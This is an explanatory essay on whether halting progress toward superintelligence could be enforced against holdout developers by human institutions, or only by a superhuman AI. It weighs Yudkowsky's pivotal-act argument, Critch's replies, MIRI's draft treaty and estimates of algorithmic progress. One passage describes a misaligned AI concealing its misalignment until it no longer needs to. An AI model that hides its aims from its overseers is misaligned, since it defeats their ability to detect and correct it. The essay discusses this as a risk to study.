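# Does Stopping Holdout AI Developers Require Superhuman Capability?

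## What does it mean to stop a holdout, and why does it matter how?

A holdout is a state, company, group or individual that openly or secretly continues AI development that others have agreed to stop or limit. Holdouts matter most when a halt aims to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, because many supporters of a halt think that one such system, built anywhere, could cause a global catastrophe. Some researchers think that only an AI of overwhelming capability could stop every holdout. Others think that chip controls, inspections, sanctions and, if necessary, sabotage could delay holdouts for long enough, with human institutions in charge throughout.

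A partial halt gains little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Both figures are times to reach the current frontier, and it is unclear how far ASI lies beyond it. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, announced a small halt that did not bind other developers. His company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026),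 he calls this a very substantial delay, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants a slower pace rather than a general halt, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

### Compute and algorithms

Most proposals for stopping holdouts work through compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its outputs, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Analysts count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation such as a multiplication. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

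AI chips vary in speed, so analysts measure them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the performance of one Nvidia H100, which carries out roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and his co-authors work, says in its *Summary* of their proposal that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, and that 16 of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, make up a cluster that a well-funded university lab might own. National quantities are far larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

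The compute needed to build a dangerous system falls over time, as better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and Scher and colleagues take the historical rate to be a threefold reduction each year. A holdout who trails the leaders benefits mainly from catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reproduce a capability that someone has already reached. Such a holdout can copy methods that others have proven or train on the outputs of their models.

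This dependence also works against the holdout. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If those estimates are about right, slowing the leader would slow the follower too, so the holdout would not keep advancing at full speed while everyone else stood still.

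### Four kinds of holdout

A state outside the agreement can work in the open, so it is easy to find, but getting enough leverage over it is difficult. The nuclear precedent is mixed. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea signed it and later left. Most observers still consider the treaty a success because more states would probably have the bomb without it. Scher and colleagues do not think a halt on ASI could succeed with a record like that, because they consider even one ASI built by a non-signatory about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

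A state inside the agreement may cheat by running a covert project, an AI programme hidden from those who would stop it. The other parties would then have to find the project in time to respond. The response window is the time between detecting a violation and the point after which no response can work. Suspicion alone can also wreck an agreement, if Washington and Beijing each assume the other is hiding chips.

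A company that its government does not restrain has no need to hide. The government could stop it with ordinary legislation but lacks the will to do so. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that only law can secure widespread compliance. But in November 2026, Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* said the American and Chinese governments had both so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

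The users of open-weight models are the most scattered. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or modify it, and nobody can recall the copies. Two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, each took more training compute than the 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow for any new model.

Their draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100e unmonitored, on the grounds that a prohibited training run on so little hardware would be infeasibly slow. That is true of training from scratch, since such a cluster would need two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and four years at half speed, which is closer to what developers achieve in practice. Someone who starts from a downloaded model needs less computation. The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model, and the same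 cluster could reach it in about five months at half speed. Nobody knows whether that much extra training could make a current open model dangerous.

### Three meanings of "stopping"

Stopping a holdout can mean preventing a dangerous system for a fixed number of years, preventing one indefinitely, or containing its effects once someone has built it. A tool that works for one of these tasks may be useless for another.

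A fixed-term pause is the most modest aim. In the Nautilus interview, the Berkeley professors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday describe a pause of perhaps ten years, during which chipmakers would produce only inference chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. Planners of such a pause can at least work out how much erosion their controls must withstand. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, ten years of it would cut that compute about 59,000-fold. This estimate holds only if research continues at its historical pace during the pause.

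How people use a slowdown also matters. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by a co-author of the Plan A proposal described below, argues that five well-used years may reduce the danger more than ten wasted ones. The same author puts the chance of a great future at 95% after a well-executed ten-year slowdown, 50% after ten years of crude limits on compute, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but they differ by 45 percentage points for two slowdowns of equal length.

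Indefinite prevention is harder because any weakness in the arrangement has more time to cause a failure. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) lists three reasons to doubt that a halt could last for many decades: agreements between rivals decay, a party that hid some of its chips at the start could eventually make progress with them, and chips and algorithms improve until academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* cites an estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the agreement would have about a one in four chance of lasting intact for twenty years, and one in eight for thirty. The risk might well fall as the institutions become established, or rise as the technology gets cheaper.

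Containment starts from a worse position because the dangerous system already exists. Defenders would have to shut it down or protect computer networks, public health and much else from it. Scher and colleagues doubt that this could work against ASI. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker, and even where defence wins in the long run, attacks may outpace it for a time. Controls would also have to cover running AI models as well as training them, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. Plan A relies on containment, but only for systems about as capable as the best human experts, and those systems would work inside guarded data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, none of those safeguards would contain a true superintelligence.

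Whether stopping holdouts requires superhuman capability depends on which of these tasks is meant. Much of the dispute is about the acute risk period, the time during which someone could build a catastrophically dangerous AI and nothing reliably prevents it. A successful fixed-term halt suspends this period, but the danger returns when the term ends unless something durable has replaced the halt. Those who want to end the period permanently often look to a pivotal act, a single deliberate action that would end it, usually imagined as done with powerful AI. Preventing anyone from building a catastrophically dangerous AI for ten or twenty years is a smaller task, and human institutions may be able to do it even if they can't end the period permanently.

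### Why the means matter

If only a superhuman system could stop the holdouts, supporters of a halt would have to build the kind of system they want to prevent, and build it before the holdouts did. They would also have to approve its plan, but they might be unable to check a plan that no human could devise, and the system's earlier good behaviour would be weak evidence that it could be trusted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a misaligned AI, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, might recognise its misalignment and conceal it until it no longer had to. Testing would not reliably expose such a failure in advance, and by the time it became obvious it might be too late to correct.

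The alternative is legible enforcement, which is carried out by human institutions whose steps and results outsiders can understand and check. An inspector can count chips, for example, and a rival state's inspector can recount them. Under the MIRI draft, a state that used force against an ASI project would have to give its reasons publicly and stop using force once the project stopped, and a council would review whether the force had been necessary and proportionate. Even this enforcement would not be fully legible, because the draft keeps the details of some model tests secret by default and conceals the identity of anonymous informants. Legibility is also no evidence that enforcement will succeed. If human institutions are too slow or too weak, a holdout may finish its work even though everyone understands what the institutions are doing.

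### Two proposals that rely on human institutions

The draft agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025 would halt progress towards ASI until it is safe to resume, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100e into a monitored facility. The coalition would track the production of new chips and restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Against holdouts, it would begin with export controls and sanctions, and as a last resort its members could carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing ASI. Governments would not have to prove a holdout's intentions, because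 the coalition would presume that any unauthorised development beyond the agreement's limits aims at ASI. A member would have to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and during that time the others could act to ensure that it did not keep the means to pursue ASI. Scher and colleagues believe that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. They accept that the political will does not exist, and they warn that a pause of five years might not be long enough.

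*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would slow AI development and then resume it. The project's announcement presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep developing AI under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had worked out how to make superintelligence safe by then. The plan's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of adoption. They also sketch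 a longer shutdown called Plan S, which one of them conceded, in the discussion under the announcement, might be the better choice. Under Plan A, human governments restrain the holdouts, but expert-level AIs do much of the safety research during the pause.

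## Why do some hold that only superhuman AI could do it?

The argument that only a superhuman system could stop every holdout comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. He made it in a 2021 debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo and again in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across all kinds of intellectual work. Yudkowsky expected that whoever built it could soon make it far more capable, and that with the methods of the time the result would almost certainly kill everyone. He therefore asked what a careful developer could do about the others if it reached AGI first.

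That developer would not have long. In 2021 Yudkowsky guessed that only a few groups would have AGI for between three months and two years, after which too many would have it for all of them to show restraint. In 2022 he said that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too.

### The premises

Yudkowsky did not write the argument out as a formal proof, but its steps are roughly these:

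1. Some developers will keep building. Chips are everywhere, and even if every powerful company and government held back, somebody else would eventually go on.
2. The compute needed to build a dangerous system keeps falling as researchers publish better methods, so weaker and weaker developers become able to build one.
3. One such system, built by anyone, is enough to kill everyone.
4. A weak intervention stops one developer and not the next.
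5. Therefore the careful developer must do something strong enough to stop all the others, and only an AI powerful enough to be dangerous itself could do it.

Yudkowsky calls an AI "weak" if it is passively safe, meaning too limited to do great harm even if it pursued the wrong aims. He compares a stronger system to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only as long as its safety features keep working. A pivotal weak act would be one that a passively safe AI could help carry out and that would still stop everyone else. Yudkowsky concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts", a line the AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022).

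The same passage gives the example of someone using a modest AI to improve public debate by having it post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. Yudkowsky thought this would do nothing to prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Even if somebody stopped Facebook, an open-source group might destroy the world a year after that.

He then argues by elimination that stopping the other developers would take superhuman AI. If people could stop them all with existing means, they could do it today without waiting for AI. He says they can't, because the other developers don't want to stop and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. That leaves a system that can find and carry out plans people could not have come up with.

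### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a sufficiently powerful act is to "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips developers use to train and run most AI. In his scenario, a developer's AGI designs microscopic self-replicating machines that spread through the open air, find the world's GPUs and melt them.

He did not recommend this. The machines would have to work all over the Earth's surface without harming people or vital infrastructure, and he thought getting an AI to design them safely would be needlessly difficult. He called the example a mild overestimate of the power required. He said he had an easier act in mind, which he didn't describe and considered just as far outside acceptable politics. Because he wasn't proposing the example, he could use it to discuss the level of power needed without having to defend a plan.

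On its own, melting the chips would only cause an expensive delay, because manufacturers would make more. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky said the act counts if the machines also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. It would then suspend AGI development until somebody chose to lift the restriction.

Other participants in the exchange doubted that even this would work. Ordinary processors can do some of the same calculations, and chip designers could study the machines and design new AI chips that the machines wouldn't recognise. One reply was that whoever controlled the machines could respond to these countermoves too. A more awkward objection was that the nearest government would arrest the team and seize its AI as soon as the chips began to melt. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not see how a developer could realistically get into a position to carry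 out the act, even if it had solved alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the aims its developers intend. He thought this political problem looked much less impossible than alignment, but he did not know how to solve it either.

### Facts and standards

The first two premises are empirical. Whether some developers would carry on depends on what governments and companies do, and the next section examines how fast compute needs fall. Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by the powerful would only postpone the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software came to a severe halt worldwide. He evidently thought such a halt was out of reach, but that is a judgement about politics.

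The premise that one dangerous system is enough to cause catastrophe is also empirical, although nobody could safely test it. If the world could survive one or two rogue systems, occasional failures of enforcement would be tolerable, as they are with most laws.

Whether a weak intervention fails depends on what counts as success. Suppose sanctions and chip controls stop nine holdouts and delay a tenth by eight years. By Yudkowsky's standard this is a failure, since the tenth holdout still ends the world, but it would be a success for governments that wanted eight years to work on alignment. Yudkowsky has since said that alignment will not be solved in a few years, and that he would hope instead for something like the enhancement of human intelligence, which presumably needs a long pause.

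Stopping every holdout is much harder than stopping any one of them. If ten holdouts can build a dangerous system, and enforcement has an independent 95% chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all ten is only about 60%. Raising that to 95% would require about a 99.5% chance of stopping each holdout. If only two holdouts could build such a system, a 95% chance of stopping each would give about a 90% chance of stopping both. The number of capable holdouts therefore matters as much as the quality of enforcement, and controls on chips may keep that number small.

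### From "none known" to "none exists"

In 2021 Yudkowsky qualified his central claim, saying that as far as he could tell, no pivotal act was within human power. By 2022 he was saying flatly that nothing like a pivotal weak act exists and that there is no reason why it should.

The failure of people in his circle to find one is some evidence for this. But they were mostly looking for something that one AI developer could do with one AI, in a world where governments took little interest, so their failure is much weaker evidence about what a group of determined states could do. His further reason, that the opponents are on about the same level, fits rival companies but not the United States and China acting together against a small country or a start-up.

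Similarly, Ngo said in the 2021 debate that someone in the 1930s who looked only at technological trends might have predicted that people would be able to build nuclear weapons in their back yards thirty years after the first one. He doubted that he could have refuted this at the time. Effective controls became easier to imagine once people knew how the weapons were made, including how to enrich uranium. Ngo suggested that controls on AI might be becoming easier to imagine too, since modern methods had made limits on compute look promising. Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but regarded AGI as far less manageable than any other technology. Ngo also expected AI to be harder to control, because it is so much more useful.

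Another weakness of the argument by elimination is that people may fail to do something because they are unwilling rather than unable, and only inability is a reason to build a superhuman AI. Governments don't need microscopic machines to destroy chips that their owners hand over, or to close factories on their own territory. Scher and colleagues write that if existing chips and the chip supply chain were gone, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for ASI. They don't propose going that far, because they want people to be able to keep using existing AI. Still, this would be a way for humans to do the equivalent of burning all GPUs and prevent rebuilding for about ten years, and the main obstacle is getting consent.

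A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch's first reply to the pivotal act argument, described this as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and unlimited political power would make special technology unnecessary. Realistic plans need some of each, and a plan with less of one needs more of the other. Yudkowsky's scenario requires so much technical power because he assumes almost no political support.

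### Critch on what the intention does to rivals

Critch wrote *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* after hearing a version of the argument from dozens of people. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if one developer builds a safe AGI and the world allows other projects to continue, one of those will probably build an unsafe AGI. He rejects the conclusion that the first developer should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. He argues that a company will probably have other surprising capabilities long before it has AGI. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

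Events so far have not supported this part of his case. AI systems have become far more capable since 2022, yet the US and Chinese governments still refuse to slow them through regulation. Better demonstrations have not yet persuaded these governments, though they may still change their minds.

Critch also objects that the intention does harm even if nobody acts on it. Staff move between companies, so rivals would learn that the developer planned to attack their property. They would fear for their own safety, partly because the attack might go wrong, and would race to reach AGI first, taking more risks on the way. The developer would also have to recruit people who were comfortable being hostile to the rest of the world. Critch expects these recruits to cooperate badly with outsiders and, as the team grows, to distrust one another. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure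 to use it before anyone could stop them.

Critch gives no cases to support these predictions about how organisations behave. He could hardly have observed any, since by his account the leading laboratories did not hold the pivotal act view. But the prediction about rivals is plausible, and it bears on the original question because a developer that frightened its competitors into going faster would have less time to make its own system safe.

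Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country were building AGI unsafely. He prefers a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics and does less incidental damage than explosives. But he thinks AI companies should not be the ones planning to use it.

One commenter answered that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". The commenter said that people who believe the United Nations or the major governments can be persuaded rarely favour unilateral acts, and that those who do favour such acts have mostly given up on persuasion. I think that is close to the real disagreement, though neither side has much evidence about how seriously frightened governments would respond.

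### Pivotal processes, and Yudkowsky's answer

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch separates the result from the way of reaching it. He agrees that humanity needs a large change of course, and he agrees with Yudkowsky that no single actor could bring it about safely. But he thinks many states and companies could each contribute a part, which he calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. One group might design the emitters while others install them in different countries. Critch does not predict that this will succeed, but he thinks it would be safer, because the world would change piece by piece, and easier, because nobody would have reason to fear that one laboratory was about to transform everything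 by force.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking what violence Critch imagined using against countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers, who would control the weapons, and how anyone could be sure that such a powerful authority would stay friendly to its citizens. A proposal can sound gentler simply because it leaves out such details, and Yudkowsky explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary these things are.

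He is right that monitoring unwilling countries implies force, or at least the threat of it, and spreading the work over many institutions does not change that. But states have long coerced one another with sanctions, sabotage and bombs, none of which requires superhuman AI. He shows that a pivotal process might be frightening, but doesn't settle whether people could carry one out.

Another commenter pointed out a more specific weakness in Critch's example. The network would have to recognise rogue AI by its behaviour, and any false alarm could lead it to attack somebody's equipment, possibly in another country. An agreement that limits chips and training runs is easier to enforce, because inspectors can look for large clusters before anyone has trained a dangerous system on them.

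Defenders of pivotal acts also objected to calling a cautious process "safer". Such a process may be less likely to cause a disaster itself, but it may still make one more likely overall if it moves so slowly that a reckless developer finishes first. This objection is strongest if somebody already has AGI and others are months behind, and weaker if the process begins years earlier.

### MIRI turns to a treaty

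MIRI spent most of its history on the technical problem of alignment, but it now argues for a halt enforced by states. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, call a halt the only acceptable response to the risk of an AI takeover. They build on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that ASI built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Yudkowsky did not help write the draft, so its details may not reflect his views.

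The draft supplies much of the detail that he found missing in Critch's proposal, including who decides, what is forbidden and when members may use force. It also comes close to the exception in his 2022 argument, since it restricts research as well as chips. A limit on hardware alone would let capabilities keep rising through better algorithms. Scher and colleagues warn that if research on algorithms continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them.

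Their belief that the agreement would be technically sufficient if implemented today is a significant concession, because they work at the institute most closely associated with the pivotal act argument. If they are right, human institutions could prevent ASI with tools that already exist or could soon be built, and the obstacle is political.

The two positions are compatible, though, because they concern different times. Yudkowsky asked what a developer could do after AGI had arrived, with rivals close behind and governments indifferent. Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone has trained a dangerous system, while controls on training are still enough. They warn that if governments wait, new methods that need less compute could make the plan inadequate. Someone could therefore accept the treaty and still believe that, if the treaty came too late, only superhuman AI would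 work.

They think a "very ASI-concerned coalition" led by the United States and China could bring other potential developers into the agreement or suppress their work, but they do not claim that a half-hearted coalition would be enough. Leaders still lack the political will, but they expect this to change once leaders understand the danger, and they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be sufficient motivation. Their technical case does not establish that frightened governments would act this way. In the meantime, they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which governments might accept with less fear.

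Even a frightened coalition might fail to stop holdouts. Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well the measures they propose would work against non-members and covert projects. World leaders might then have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building ASI themselves.

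## How fast does the computing power needed for a dangerous system fall?

World leaders can't judge how likely a covert project is to succeed without some idea of how much computing power it needs, and that amount falls as methods improve. Suppose a capability takes C(0) FLOP of training compute today, and the requirement falls by a factor of a each year. After t years it takes

C(t) = C(0) / aᵗ

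A holdout that can manage only B FLOP must therefore wait ln(C(0)/B) / ln(a) years. Because the fall compounds, modest differences in the yearly rate soon have a large effect on the requirement. Over five years, a threefold yearly fall cuts it about 240-fold, and a tenfold yearly fall cuts it 100,000-fold. Researchers have estimated a for existing language models, but nobody knows C(0) for a dangerous one.

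### How researchers estimate the rate

The usual estimate of a threefold fall each year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard texts. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its number of parameters and the amount of text it learned from. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each word of text more effective every year, and estimated the yearly increase that best fitted the data. In their preferred version of the formula, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of about 1.8 to 6.3.

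The transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, accounts for a good part of this fall. Ho and colleagues estimate that it alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of average progress. Their study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out any gains from later stages of training. Developers also adopted better methods while increasing their budgets, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

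Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability scale. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share the same methods and data but differ in size. They modelled capability as k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the return to extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

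The estimate's weak point is k, because it depends on only twelve models. Using Llama 2 alone would give a fourfold yearly saving, using Llama 3.1 alone would give a twentyfold saving, and the full range is 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gave a much faster rate. Its author, Aaron Scher, is also the first-named author of MIRI's draft agreement. He used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, he found the smallest training run that had reached that score by each date, then fitted a line to those minimums. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in computing power per year, and an average weighted by his own judgement of the data was about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, his overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

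One commenter objected that the results were far too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter much, since the slopes for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The commenter also suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were inflating the result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16.

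Other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and training figures leave out the extra compute that newer "reasoning" models use when they answer. Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried almost the same method in an appendix and considered it unreliable. They got a median of about tenfold, with a range of 2-fold to 400-fold.

A simpler comparison supports a fast rate. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed falls roughly 40-fold a year. But this estimate comes from a single pair of models, which Scher chose partly because both were unusually efficient for their time.

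The commenter's own forecast was also close to Scher's. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that the least compute needed to train an equally good model would fall 20-fold within a year, to about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The commenter predicted a 13-fold fall, to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, but maintained that benchmark scores exaggerate the real progress.

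Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he suggested that his guess might vary from day to day. Some estimates remain lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looked at the falling price of running open models, removed the part due to cheaper hardware, and found that better algorithms cut costs about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives that result a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 and notes that it is close to the older pretraining rate. But the price of running a model is only indirect evidence about the cost of training one.

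I think the most likely range for recent models is 3 to 20, but the evidence doesn't decisively rule out 2 or 50.

### Copying and leading

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher estimated catch-up progress, which concerns capabilities that somebody has already reached. Frontier progress is the extent to which better methods help a leading developer reach capabilities that nobody has reached yet. It is harder to observe because it depends on how well the old methods would have done with today's budgets.

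Catch-up is probably faster, because a follower knows that the goal is attainable and can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the original, so only a developer with access to the larger model or its outputs can save compute this way.

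The catch-up rates of 16 to 60 apply to a holdout rebuilding the best models that existed when the halt began. They are probably too high for estimating how soon it could go beyond those models. A halt that began in time would stop the leaders before any of them had trained a dangerous system, so the holdout would have no dangerous model to copy. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce known capabilities, but doesn't by itself produce new ones. The holdout would have to advance the frontier on its own, with far less compute than the leaders had when they stopped.

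### Sixteen chips

The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A cluster of that size, running at 40% of full speed, delivers about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This section therefore takes as its target a 2025 model that needed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Without further progress, the cluster would take about 2,500 years to train it.

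Progress makes the wait much shorter. The table gives the time from 2025 until a run at the draft's legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could match that model, and until a one-year run on the cluster could.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 3.5 | 4.4 |
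| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 16-fold | 3.0 months | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 60-fold | 2.0 months | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The cluster would then need another year to do the run. It could reach less ambitious targets sooner. Scher forecasts that training a model as good as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp will take 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly what the cluster can do in a year.

By the same formula, the cluster would stay short of the 2025 model for ten years only if the requirement fell by less than about 2.2-fold a year, and for twenty years only if it fell by less than 1.5-fold. Lowering the chip limit from sixteen H100s to one would gain only two and a half years if the requirement fell threefold a year, and about eight months if it fell 60-fold.

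All these figures assume that methods keep improving at a steady pace during the halt, that the holdout receives every improvement, and that each improvement helps a small cluster as much as a huge data centre. There is now experimental evidence against the last assumption.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change from the older LSTM design to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

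They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. To reach an easy target for prediction error, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach a harder target, which took more compute, it needed 29 times less. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so a developer who only trains larger transformers will appear to have found better algorithms.

Gundlach and colleagues extend the trend to 2023 compute budgets and account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain over the LSTM. The transformer contributes a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, contributes another factor of 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of only about 2.6 over eleven years, or 9% a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives the same remainder from an earlier version of their figures.

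The transformer and Chinchilla scaling are public, so a holdout already has both. If its future gains came at only 9% a year, the sixteen-chip cluster would need about 90 years to match the 2025 model. That estimate is surely too long, because the experiments don't cover post-training, which turns a raw model into a useful assistant or reasoner, and Gundlach and colleagues left gains from better training data out of their totals because the estimates were so uncertain. The experiments were also small. The largest used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the result for 2023 extends the trend by five orders of magnitude.

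A cheap replication of OpenAI's GPT-2 gives a less extreme figure for small budgets. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it with Nanochat, a small model he trained for about $73. Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attributes about sixfold of this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100-fold or so came from better methods and data over seven years, which is nearly twofold a year. At this rate, the sixteen-chip cluster would take about twelve years to catch up with the 2025 model. Byrnes guesses that better data contributed most, at eightfold, so a holdout's progress may depend heavily on what data it can get.

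But GPT-2 is a very old and weak model, and the same comparison for more recent models looks worse for a halt. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad knowledge test. It derives a two- to fivefold yearly gain in compute efficiency from such comparisons.

### Progress without larger computers

Suppose a halt froze the size of training runs but left research on methods free. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple, deliberately extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the available methods and T is the training compute. In this model, better methods would raise capability only until A reached T. After that, capability would rise only if somebody trained with more compute.

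The same paper gives a reason why this might not hold under a halt. Developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were building ever larger models. If large runs were illegal, researchers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work well on small ones, and nobody knows how many such methods exist. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities rose in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

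Research may also need large computers, since developers have to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Training models to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2. Without a large computer, people could have thought of such ideas but could not have found out whether they worked.

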